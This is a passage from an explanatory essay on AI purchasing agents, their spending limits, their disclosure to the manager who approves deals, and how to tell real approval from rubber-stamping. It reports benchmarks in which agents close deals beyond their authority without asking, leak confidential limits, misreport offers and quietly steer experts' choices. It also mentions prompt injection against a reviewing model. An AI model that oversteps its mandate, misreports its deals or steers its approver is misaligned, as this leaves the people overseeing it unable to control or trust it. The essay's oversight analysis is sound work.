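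In takeovers, buyers can shift value from the price into other terms. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), an earlier summary of the takeover research, describes deals just under the limit in which the buyer paid a lower premium but was more likely to offer the company's owners and managers other benefits. These included extra payments if the business did well, longer insurance cover for its directors, or a job for its chief executive. Buyers also agreed to bear larger losses before claiming damages from the sellers. A firm that reviewed its agent's deals by price alone would miss these terms.

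### When avoiding the rule helps

The studies disagree about how much harm this does. In Colombia, purchases clustered below the tender limit attracted 3.52 bidders on average, compared with 6.97 for those just above it. Their discounts were also smaller, at 4.6% of the estimated value compared with 8.7%. *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024) found that giving Hungarian officials more freedom below a limit raised prices and led them to choose less productive contractors. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) reports that in later Czech reforms, tighter limits lowered final prices, though not for firms with political connections, while looser limits left prices unchanged.

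Italy is the main counterexample. In *Procurement with Manipulation* (2022), Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues studied public works from 2000 to 2005, when officials had more freedom to choose bidders for contracts below €200,000 and €300,000. Manipulated contracts had fewer bidders, but the work finished sooner, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. After a 2006 reform moved the limit, manipulation fell and results got worse. Coviello and colleagues think officials were mainly avoiding overly strict rules so they could hire contractors they knew to be reliable. Ivars and Olave Cruz likewise found almost no harm at Colombia's lower limit.

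If the firm finds a cluster of orders just below €25,000, it should therefore read some of them before assuming that it has lost money. If they are good deals, its review may be too slow or its threshold too low. But the Italian defence depends on officials' knowledge of their contractors, which an agent that trims an order only to avoid waiting does not have.

### AI agents and their limits

Liu tested how well AI agents respect the limits in their mandates, using a benchmark of 1,764 scenarios. The scenarios combine 252 situations with seven ways the counterparty might behave, such as making very low offers or inventing a deadline. Liu ran 17 open-weight models on 1,435 scenarios and kept the rest for development.

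In 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model, agents agreed to terms that required approval or shared a protected document without getting that approval. The delay from asking does not explain this well, because asking used only one of the agent's ten turns and the simulated principal answered at once. The principal also approved any offer within its current limit, so many of these agents would have received approval if they had asked.

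The best model reached the right outcome without breaking any of the three main duties (loyalty, authority and confidentiality) in 75% of episodes, and the weakest did so in 6%. A simple rule-based program did so in 92%, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built. 48% of agreements broke at least one of these duties. Of the agreements reached after a principal tightened the mandate, 13% met the old limit but not the new one.

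Agents also revealed the limit up to which they could accept a deal without approval in up to 20% of episodes, depending on the model, and the scripted counterparty exploited it. Liu doesn't count this as a breach, because such a figure sounds more like an opening demand than a secret. Revealing it can still cost the firm money. Suppose a supplier would have sold the firm a machine for €22,000, but the agent writes that it can close immediately at anything under €25,000. The supplier asks for €24,900. The firm pays €2,900 more than it had to, and the manager never sees the order because the price is under the limit.

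Liu did not test the leading companies' most capable models, so these rates may not apply to those models. Each episode also covered a single negotiation over a single amount, so agents could not split an order or move cost into a clause. The benchmark therefore measures how often agents overstep a limit, but provides little evidence of how often they would find a way around one.

### Adding up the orders

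A cumulative cap applies the threshold to everything the firm buys from one counterparty over a period. If the period is 90 days, the second pump order brings the total to €40,000 and goes to the manager. The period should move forward day by day, because if the cap reset each month, an agent could buy 100 pumps on 31 March and 100 more on 1 April without review.

The software should also count later additions, so that a €24,000 contract returns for review if the agent agrees to add €12,000 of work. It also has to reserve the money before an agent accepts an offer. Otherwise, if the firm has already spent €15,000 with a supplier, two agents could check the total at the same time, each find room for a €9,000 order, and together bring the total to €33,000.

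Agents can still get past a cap on each supplier by buying from two suppliers, or from two companies with the same owner. A second cap on each type of product would catch this, but it would also catch ordinary repeat purchases. A firm that spends €3,000 a week on packaging would pass a €25,000 cap in the ninth week, and almost every order after that would go to the manager. She could instead approve a yearly packaging budget once, with fixed prices and a maximum quantity, and review only the orders that fall outside it.

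### Putting the limit in code

Liu's test of a block in software, on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, also compared the block with two sets of stricter instructions.

| Safeguard | Episodes with a breach of authority | Episodes ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 12% | 59% |
| Added checklist of duties | 8% | 55% |
| Strict loyalty instructions | 3% | 26% |
| Check in code | 2% | 54% |

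The strict instructions, which Liu took from another benchmark, prevented almost as many breaches as the code, but they also prevented more than half of the deals. The code removed nearly all unauthorised agreements while preventing far fewer deals. It also reduced agreements beyond the principal's final limit from 4% of episodes to none. But leaks in conversation continued, and the share of episodes that met all of Liu's requirements rose only from 30% to 33%, which could be due to chance.

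Code also enforces limits only on the amounts it counts. To catch the packaging machine, the firm would have to compare the threshold with the purchase price plus the likely repair charges. That requires an estimate of the number of repair visits, which should come from someone other than the supplier. If the software can't estimate a charge in a contract, it can send the deal to the manager. It can also withhold payment until the warehouse confirms that the full quantity has arrived, which would have exposed the missing ibuprofen.

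### Hiding or varying the threshold

A supplier that doesn't know the review threshold can't price an order just below it. The firm can also keep the threshold from its own agent, so the agent can't reveal it, and let separate software decide which deals to hold for review. As with the pump order, this is safe only if the supplier knows that no contract exists until the firm confirms the deal.

Suppliers can often infer a secret review threshold from how long the firm takes to confirm orders. If the firm confirms a €24,000 order in seconds and a €26,000 order the next day, the supplier can guess that only the second needed review. A supplier that knows only that the threshold lies between €10,000 and €42,000 could in principle narrow it to within €1,000 in five orders, by halving the range each time. Confirming every order after the same delay would prevent this, but it would slow down the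 small orders that the threshold was meant to speed up.

Changing the threshold once a year does little if everyone can look it up, as the Colombian officials showed. A better method is to draw a new threshold at random for each order, say between €15,000 and €35,000. Trimming an order from €26,000 to €24,900 then lowers its chance of review only from 55% to just under 50%. The drawback is that reviewers will waste time on some €16,000 orders and miss some €34,000 ones.

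### Reviewing some small deals at random

The firm could also have the manager review a random 5% of its 900 small contracts, or 45 contracts, at a cost of €2,700. If 2% of the contracts are bad and she catches 60% of those, the reviews directly prevent only about €1,080 of loss, less than they cost. The main reason to do them is that the firm otherwise learns almost nothing about the deals its agent closes alone.

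However, a sample of 45 has a 40% chance of containing no bad contracts, so one clean year is weak evidence. The firm can learn more from the same hours of review by first counting its orders by size, which takes almost no effort. If the agent usually closes eight orders in each €1,000 range but forty between €24,000 and €25,000, the manager should take most of her sample from those forty. She should still read a few of the others, since split orders could be any size. The firm must then correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates its overall share of bad deals.

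Random checks may also discourage suppliers from padding small orders. They won't change the agent's conduct unless someone uses the results to correct its instructions or software.

The firm's software can choose its sample after the terms are final but before the firm confirms the order, while the manager can still refuse it. The US Federal Trade Commission looked at some small takeovers much later. In early 2020, it began investigating takeovers since 2010 by Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft that had been too small to require notification, CLS Blue Sky Blog reports. By then, the companies had owned some of those businesses for years.

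## What the agent must tell the person who approves

Even when a deal reaches the purchasing manager, she may approve it because she never learned a fact that would have made her refuse. Disclosure is meaningful if it gives the signer the facts that could change her answer, in a form she can use in the time she has. A forty-page contract with the agent's messages attached contains every relevant fact, but a manager with six minutes to review it will learn little from it.

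An approver who signs forty contracts in a four-hour morning has six minutes for each. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their AI agents produce. Reading more also keeps everyone else waiting. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same research that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude waiting for a person.

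The form of a disclosure matters as much as its length. "Either party may terminate on 90 days' notice before expiry" and "Last day to cancel: 2 October" can describe the same clause, but only the second gives the manager a date to put in her calendar.

### What makes a fact material

US securities law has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because shareholders often vote on deals that other people negotiated. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), shareholders had approved the sale of their company's assets to a buyer that owned about a third of the company's shares. One shareholder sued, claiming that the documents left out facts about how much control the buyer already had. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The shareholder who sues does not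 have to prove that disclosing the fact would have changed the vote.

The Court rejected a lower court's looser test, which covered anything a shareholder "might" consider important. It feared that companies would protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivia. An agent that must report every fact that "could" change a signer's decision could bury the signer in the same way, since almost any fact could change it.

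A later case, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), suggests how to decide what to leave out. A company had falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks. The Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter. A firm can apply the same idea to each line of a report. If the manager's time costs €60 an hour, reading a line for ten seconds costs about 17 cents. If a clause has a one in 1,000 chance of costing the firm €20,000, and the manager would act on the warning 60% of the time, the line is worth €12. If a new invoice address has a one in 1,000 chance of causing €50 of extra work, and the manager is equally likely to act on it, the line is worth 3 cents. That is less than the cost of reading it, so the agent should leave it out.

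A fixed percentage threshold isn't enough to decide what the agent must disclose. In 1999 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission warned companies against treating every error below 5% as immaterial, because a small error can turn a loss into a profit. In a supplier contract, changing "may renew" to "will renew" turns an option into an obligation without changing the price.

Securities law uses a reasonable-investor standard because a company writes to thousands of people at once. An agent reports to one signer and may know a good deal about what her firm wants. Section 8.11 of the Restatement reflects this by requiring human agents to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know, or should know, the principal would want. If the signer has mentioned that a factory may close next year, the agent should put any long commitment at the top of its report, even if most buyers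 would consider it unimportant.

Software has no duty of its own to inform the person who approves a deal, so whoever sets up the agent has to build disclosure in. If they don't, the approver has little recourse, because the protection for people who ratify a deal without knowing the facts seldom covers an ordinary approval.

### One page for one contract

In this invented example, a firm pays €3,200 a month for waste collection at a factory, and the contract ends on 31 December. In early December, the manager tells the agent to arrange two collections a week for the next 12 months, at no more than €3,200 a month. The agent negotiates a tentative deal at €3,000 a month. A page like this would give her enough information to decide whether to approve it.

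| Item | What the manager reads | What she might do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact terms | Two collections a week at €3,000 a month, 1 January to 31 December. Renews for 24 months at €3,150 a month unless the firm cancels by 2 October. | Refuse, or ask for the renewal to go |
| Departures from the mandate and the usual contract | The mandate was for 12 months. The firm's usual contract ends unless both sides renew it. | Decide whether to make an exception |
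| Worst-case cost | €111,600 over three years, if nobody cancels in time. | Pass it to someone who may commit that much |
| Concessions made | Accepted the automatic renewal in return for €100 a month off the price. | Reverse the trade |
| Alternatives refused | Same supplier without the renewal: €3,100. Second supplier: €3,050, with one month's notice. No others contacted. | Take one of these, or ask for more quotes |
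| Information given to the supplier | The date the current contract ends, and that the factory can't go a week without collection. | Get a firm rival offer before bargaining again |
| Conflicts of interest | The company that provides the agent earns a 2% commission from this supplier and none from the second. | Look at the second offer herself |
| Uncertainty | The agent assumed the factory would stay open and produce as much waste as now. It didn't confirm that the price includes landfill tax. | Correct the assumption, or have the agent ask |
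| Deadline | The supplier wants an answer by Friday at 5 p.m. The second supplier's offer is open until 15 December. | Take the weekend |

The first three lines overlap on purpose, because she might read the exact terms without remembering that she asked for 12 months or noticing that the renewal triples the sum at stake. She can also use the worst-case figure to check the trade-off the agent made. Accepting the renewal saves €1,200 in the first year but exposes the firm to €75,600 in the next two. The €3,100 offer is better if there is more than a 1.6% chance that the firm will stop needing the service and forget to cancel.

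If she sees the refused alternatives, she can choose between three offers that differ by at most €100 a month, two of which let her leave. Otherwise she is only deciding whether €3,000 seems reasonable, and it does.

The agent should report what it told the supplier, even though nobody can take it back. If the supplier knows that the factory can't go without collection, its refusal to go below €3,000 is weaker evidence that €3,000 is its best price. Disclosure is also a common weakness in agents. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as personal agents working through a platform with its own interests. The platform's requests for data and the users' rules about consent caused more trouble than the order in which the platform ranked its options. The most faithful models were also the least intrusive, so an agent can report what matters without bothering its user with everything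 else.

A deadline can reflect a real constraint, such as a factory needing a collection in January, or it can be a bargaining tactic, such as a supplier setting a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday when it may well still take the order on Monday. An approver who sees only "Respond by Friday" can't tell which kind of deadline it is.

### A true summary without the renewal

Suppose the agent had sent the manager this instead: "12 months of waste collection, twice a week, at €3,000 a month. This is €200 below your limit and 6% less than you pay now." Every statement is true. She would be right to approve the deal based on those facts, and a careful signer would approve it as quickly as a careless one.

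Securities lawyers call this a half-truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b), the main antifraud rule, when an omission makes a company's statement misleading, but not over pure silence. "12 months" is misleading in this way because it suggests that the commitment ends after a year. If the agent had reported only the monthly price, the omission would look more like pure silence, but it would cost the firm the same amount.

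The firm's rule should therefore be stricter than the law's and require the agent to fill in every line, writing "none" where there is nothing to report. A blank is easy to overlook, but if the deal does renew automatically, "Automatic renewal: none" is a false statement that someone can later find in the records.

The renewal would appear in several places on the nine-line page, so the manager could catch it even if the agent left it out of the first. A one-year deal at €3,000 a month costs €36,000, and a worst case of €111,600 would make her wonder where the rest came from. But if the agent missed the clause entirely, it would write €36,000 as the worst case and "none" under departures, and the nine lines would be consistent but wrong. Adding more lines doesn't help unless some of them come from a source other than the agent.

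### Prices that look fair

Even a complete and correct page may not let the manager tell whether €3,000 is a good price. *Project Deal* shows how hard it is to judge a price from the deal alone.

In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 participants a $100 budget each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, then represented every participant in a market with more than 500 listed items. It made 186 real deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without human approval. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market whose trades nobody carried out. In two of the four versions, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

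Comparing the same items across the four versions isolates the effect of the agent. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each gap is about a fifth of a typical sale. One lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The agents chose their own trading partners, so Anthropic cautions that the estimates could be too high if Opus was better at finding promising trades.

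Participants rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically (4.05 and 4.06 out of 7), which suggests they didn't notice the difference. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction, but it gives no sign that people with worse deals felt cheated. Of all participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

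The participants could compare their results from all four markets when they filled in the survey, which is more than a signer can normally do. But the survey question was whether each deal was fair, and $35 for a lab-grown ruby may well be fair. A signer wants to know whether she could have got more, and she is more likely to work that out if the agent shows the comparison as a single number next to the price.

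Telling an agent to bargain harder doesn't make up for a weaker model. Participants in *Project Deal* who asked for aggressive bargaining got no significant advantage once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. After the book trades in *Project Swap*, Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again made more difference than the instructions. A firm that moves its negotiations to a cheaper model should probably tell its signers, since they are unlikely to detect the change from the deals.

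*Project Swap* also supports including the line on uncertainty, because its agents were limited mainly by how little they knew about the participants. The signer is best placed to fill such a gap, provided she can see what the agent assumed.

### "Below your limit" is a poor comparison

Agents tend to compare a price with the principal's limit, because they always have that number. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* shows why this can mislead. In its marketplace test, an agent buys one product from a seller's agent. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and neither knows the other's. A measure called outcome optimality gives the share of the available gain that the buyer's agent captured:

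(buyer's maximum − price paid) / (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

Suppose the manager would pay up to €25,000 for a machine, and the supplier would sell for €20,000. If the agent buys it for €24,800, the score is 200/5,000, or 0.04. The agent can truthfully report that it beat the limit by €200, even though the supplier kept 96% of the €5,000 gain.

All four models that Microsoft tested closed nearly every deal and scored at or close to zero in this market. The seller always opened above the buyer's maximum, and the agents mostly bargained the price down to just below it. Telling the agents to push for the best possible outcome helped GPT-5.4 most, but raised its score by only 0.12. These models are no longer the best available, and the test covered only price, so the agents had no other terms to trade. Still, an agent can bring back a deal like this without being dishonest or lazy.

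Microsoft scored the bargaining process separately from the outcome, by comparing each of the agent's moves with what a competent negotiator would do, such as gathering information first and making a counteroffer before accepting. GPT-4.1 did badly on both process and outcome in 95% of the tasks. The other three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, bargained diligently in about 90% of theirs and still got poor prices. A manager who reads eight rounds of haggling may therefore trust the price more than they should.

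Some agents hardly bargain. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* is a simulated market in which customers' agents choose between competing businesses. According to Gagan Bansal, who presented the work, 80% to 100% of agents took the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. With good search results, the strongest models of the time got customers close to the best possible outcome. But when the researchers raised the number of results from 3 to 100, almost every model did worse, because the agents still contacted only a few businesses.

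The line on alternatives should give the number of offers the agent received, because "chosen from 100 suppliers" can be true even if the agent looked at a list of 100 and accepted the first reply.

In a real negotiation nobody can calculate the share of the gain, because the supplier's minimum is secret. The manager needs a substitute from outside the deal, which calls for a tenth line on the page:

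| Item | What the manager reads | What she might do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The firm's two other factories pay €2,700 and €2,800 a month for the same service. | Reopen the price |

The new contract looked 6% cheaper than the old one, but it now looks 7% to 11% more expensive than it should be. The firm's accounting software can supply these figures, and the firm should decide in advance which comparison the agent must use. If the agent chooses, it could report that it negotiated the supplier down 9% from an opening price of €3,300, which is true but nearly useless because the supplier set that opening price.

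The approver has more need to know what other customers pay as suppliers adopt their own pricing agents. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026), a theoretical paper, describes sellers' agents that estimate how much each buyer would pay. It cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price and cut customers' total gain by 23%. More than 60% of those customers paid less than they would have under the single price. A comparison with other customers' prices would have reassured most of them and been most useful to the minority who paid more. Last year's price from the same supplier is a weaker guide, since the supplier may have personalised that too.

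### Why disclosure often fails

Plenty of evidence shows that people ignore disclosures or respond to them badly. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those left before they could have read more than a small part of it.

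Those shoppers had little reason to read the text, because it was long, they couldn't change it, and the product was usually cheap. The manager has more reason to read, because she can refuse the deal or ask for different terms, and reading is part of her job. The finding mainly suggests that attaching the full contract is not enough disclosure. But it also applies to the one-page version if she sees forty a day and 98% of them contain nothing she would act on.

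*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can even make people's judgments less accurate. People guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had a better view of the jars. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when this was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it. The guessers discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but the extra discount was less than $3, so their guesses were further from the truth than when the conflict was secret.

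The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and it is unclear whether a language model would do the same. The guessers' mistake is more worrying for the waste contract. A manager who reads about the 2% commission knows that she should trust the recommendation less, but not how much less. Seeing the second supplier's actual offer would help her far more than the warning.

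Better still, the firm could choose a provider that takes no commission from suppliers. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that disclosure improved advice when advisers could avoid conflicts of interest, because many then avoided them so that they had none to disclose. Much of the value of the conflict line may therefore come from leading the firm to choose such a provider before any deal comes up for approval.

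Explanations from AI systems can also lead people to accept wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

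*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), found an exception. Participants solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, they accepted fewer of its wrong answers when an explanation made the answers easy to check. Explanations seem to help when the reader can test them with less effort than doing the work herself.

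In the waste contract example, the agent could give the manager an explanation of the renewal term or a fact she can check. "Automatic renewal is normal in this industry" gives her a reason to stop thinking, and she can't check it from her desk. If the agent writes "Renewal: clause 9, second sentence" and links to the text, she can check it in twenty seconds. A report made of checkable facts will probably avoid some of the problems that explanations cause, although nobody seems to have tested this on people approving negotiated deals.

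### Who should write the page

The negotiating agent is the obvious choice to write the account for the signer because it took part in the negotiation, but it also has the most influence over the result. It can misreport some offers, as Pan and colleagues' agents did, and it can steer the signer even when its account is entirely honest.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured this kind of steering in a randomised trial (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*). Fifty practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of working out what causes what) used an AI coding agent to analyse data about an advice programme for farms, then recommended whether to extend or end it. The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar spent, according to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). For each choice, a coin flip decided which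 option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the agent had instructions to stay honest and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments to justify their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The paper contrasts these results with the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

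The trial was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was 17 percentage points, which was weaker than its effect on the analysis and could have been due to chance. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. A signer who reads one page also has much less contact with the agent than someone who works with it for an hour.

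Still, many deals depend on choices of this kind. Whether €100 a month is worth an automatic renewal depends on how likely the factory is to close and how good the firm is at remembering dates. An agent that has already accepted the renewal can argue for it honestly, and the manager may well adopt the agent's reasoning and later remember it as her own.

The agent should still contribute to the report. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. As remedies, the article lists having the agent present the strongest case on both sides or ask for the person's view before giving its own. Turner similarly suggests instructing the assistant to point out each choice and explain why the analyst might decide differently. The manager's report could present the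 terms, the comparison and the alternatives first, and the agent's recommendation last.

A second model can write the page for the approver from the contract, the mandate and the messages. It did not negotiate the deal, so it has no work of its own to defend, and it might find a renewal clause that the negotiating agent overlooked. But if both agents run on the same model, the second may overlook the same clause. Any second model is also exposed to prompt injection, because it reads text that the supplier wrote.

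The second model could also write the case for refusing. For the waste contract, it could write that the firm saves €1,200 but risks €75,600 if somebody forgets one date. But a model that must always object will also find fault with good deals, which are far more common than bad ones. In the earlier example of the firm with 1,000 contracts, raising the false rejection rate by one percentage point costs as much as raising the catch rate by 12 points saves. The model should therefore be allowed to answer that it found no good reason to refuse.

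Fixed fields avoid the problem of persuasion. If both sides negotiate by filling in a template, ordinary software can copy the start date, end date, renewal period, notice date and price onto the manager's screen and calculate the worst case from them. No model has to interpret the terms, and no one can leave out the renewal because it seemed unimportant. But if a supplier can also add free text, it can put the renewal under "special conditions", where the software won't copy it. The software should therefore at least show that the contract contains, for example, 140 words outside the template.

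Xie's model gives a reason to expect only limited help from such fields. In the model, verification can rescue a trade only if it covers the point in dispute, and proof that an agent followed its rules doesn't prove that the price was right. The renewal field shows how long the firm is committed, but not whether €3,000 is too much.

The firm should divide the ten lines among several sources, because no single one can fill them all in well. Software can take the terms, the worst-case cost and the comparison from the contract and the accounts. A second model can search the messages for departures, concessions, refused offers, deadlines and leaked information, and quote the relevant sentence for each so that the manager can check it. The purchasing department should fill in the conflicts of interest, since the agent may not have information about the commission its provider earns. The agent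 should fill in only the assumptions it made, which nobody else can report.

The agent's description of a deal will sometimes conflict with the software's calculations. If the agent describes a 12-month contract and the software calculates a 36-month commitment, the system should show the manager both figures. Showing only one would remove the best warning on the page. The user in Pan and colleagues' game noticed the missing ball because of a mismatch like this.

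## How to tell a rubber stamp from a quick but real approval

A manager may see the software's 36-month commitment next to the agent's "12 months" and press yes without reacting to either. Her approval is a rubber stamp if she would have given it however bad the deal was, even if she spent an hour on it. If her answer depends on the quality of the deal, the approval is real even when it takes five seconds.

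Nobody can tell from a single approval whether the reviewer would have refused a worse deal, because that deal never arrived. Over many deals, we can compare her catch rate (the share of bad deals she rejects) with her false rejection rate (the share of good deals she rejects). If her catch rate is higher, her approvals respond to quality. If the two rates are equal, her review protects the firm no better than rejecting the same share of deals at random.

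### Why the approval rate proves little

Catch rates are hard to measure, so a firm may be tempted to count how often its managers say yes. If p is the share of bad deals, d the catch rate and f the false rejection rate, a manager approves this share of deals:

1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f

In the firm with 1,000 contracts, 20 are bad. A reviewer who catches 60% of the bad contracts and refuses 2% of the good ones refuses 12 bad contracts and about 20 good ones, so she approves 96.8% overall. Someone who refuses 3% of contracts at random approves 97%.

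| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Approval rate | Bad deals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 0% | 98% | 0 |
| Careful but fallible | 60% | 2% | 96.8% | 8 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 3% | 3% | 97% | 19 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20 |

The perfect reviewer approves more deals than the random one. If the firm told its managers to refuse at least 3% of deals, only the random reviewer would meet the target.

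Youden's index, the catch rate minus the false rejection rate, distinguishes the careful reviewer, who scores 58 percentage points, from the random one, who scores zero. The firm still needs both rates to decide whether review is worth its cost. A reviewer who catches 10% of bad deals and wrongly refuses 2% of good ones is not quite a rubber stamp, but on the earlier figures she costs the firm more than she saves it.

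A cheap first check is to have an expert reread the refused deals. Of the careful reviewer's 32 refusals, 12 were bad deals, or 38%. Of the random reviewer's 30, fewer than one was bad on average. The approved deals are harder to check, because only eight of the careful reviewer's 968 approvals were bad deals. To measure the share of bad deals she catches, the firm needs to check a large sample of approvals or plant some deals that it knows to be bad.

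An average catch rate can also be misleading. Suppose 12 of the 20 bad deals have a wrong price and 8 have a harmful clause. A manager who catches every wrong price but no harmful clause has a catch rate of 60%, which hides the fact that her approval is real only for prices and she is rubber-stamping the clauses. The firm should therefore measure the catch rate separately for each kind of problem.

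A low refusal rate may even be a sign that the manager has control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, point out that subordinates stop proposing what they expect the boss to reject, so counting how often she overrules them understates her influence. An AI agent that keeps a record of past refusals could also stop proposing terms the manager is likely to reject. If she turns down four deals with automatic renewals and the agent stops accepting that term, her approval rate rises because the agent has adjusted to her refusals.

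### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager with an approve button has formal authority, but if all she knows about a deal is that the agent recommends it, the agent has the real authority.

Their model describes a boss and a human subordinate choosing among several projects, and each can put effort into learning which ones are worthwhile. If the boss learns enough, she picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his favourite, which is worth α × B to her on average. The number α is at most 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If neither learns anything, they do nothing. When the boss has a chance E of learning enough and the subordinate a chance e, her expected gain, before the cost of her effort,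 is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

For example, suppose the best available order is worth €10,000 to a firm. A human buyer finds his favourite order 90% of the time, and it is worth 80% as much to his manager as the best one, or €8,000. If she never looks into the orders herself, she can expect 0.9 × €8,000, or €7,200. If she learns enough to choose for herself half the time, she can expect €8,600. Checking gains her €1,400, but it would gain her only €500 if the buyer always wanted the same order as she does, so a manager has less reason to check people whose interests match hers.

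But her checking can also discourage the buyer from preparing. He gets his favourite order only when she doesn't know enough to overrule him, so the more she learns, the less he gains from preparing. If he then finds a suitable order only 50% of the time, her expected gain falls to €7,000, which is less than she would get by not checking at all, even if her time were free.

For this reason, Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss should have somewhat more subordinates than she can supervise well. Her promise not to interfere is believable when she is overloaded. They note that a promise to spend the afternoon playing golf would not be believable, because she could always come back to the office.

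This argument for looking away is much weaker when the subordinate is software. Pan and colleagues' agents made more offers when they had an active user who could refuse the deal. The main drawback of checking an AI agent is probably the time it takes the manager, plus any delay. The people who set up the agent may still lose initiative, for instance if a director keeps overruling the playbook that the purchasing team wrote. Even among people, the argument doesn't cover conduct that everyone knows in advance is wrong, such as embezzlement, where Aghion and Tirole expect more checking to improve behaviour. Using software to check that an order is below the cap doesn't reduce anyone's initiative either.

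### When it is rational to defer

A manager who hasn't read a deal can still work out whether to approve or refuse it. In the earlier example, a good deal gains the firm 5% of its value, a bad one loses 20%, and 2% of deals are bad. Approving unread therefore gains an average of 4.5% of the deal's value, while refusing gains nothing. She should approve unless more than one deal in five is bad.

On the same figures, reading the deal first is better still if it is worth more than about €42,000. A rubber stamp is therefore the best use of her time on a €10,000 contract but wastes money on a €200,000 one. The firm could just as well let its agent close the smaller contract alone, which would at least keep anyone from taking her signature as evidence that she had checked it.

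The €500 software tool with an unlimited indemnity, however, might gain the firm €25 but carries an expected loss of €500, so she should refuse it unread. Aghion and Tirole say in a footnote that if some proposals would harm the boss, she should follow the subordinate only once he has given her verifiable evidence that his proposal isn't one of them. An agent could provide such evidence by linking to a clause that caps liability, but its assurance that the terms are standard would not be enough.

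**Justified trust** in an agent also has to change with the agent's record. If the firm switches to a cheaper model and the share of bad deals rises from 2% to 10%, the contract size above which reading is worthwhile falls from about €42,000 to about €5,400. A manager whose trust was justified would now start reading the €10,000 contracts, so one who keeps approving them unread was not relying on the record.

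A reviewer who leaves small matters alone is not rubber-stamping. Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who understands her subordinates' proposals and would prefer something slightly different, but overrules them only when a lot is at stake. She has real authority even if she rarely refuses, because she would refuse a proposal that did serious harm.

Time pressure moves real authority to the subordinate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss investigates less when the decision is more urgent, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't investigate at all. A supplier's deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday can have this effect whether or not it is genuine. Aghion and Tirole also suggest, though they don't model this, that a subordinate may delay a proposal that suits him better than the boss so that she has less time to examine it. A deal that reaches the manager ten minutes before the deadline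 therefore deserves more suspicion than one that arrives on Tuesday.

### What the law counts as human involvement

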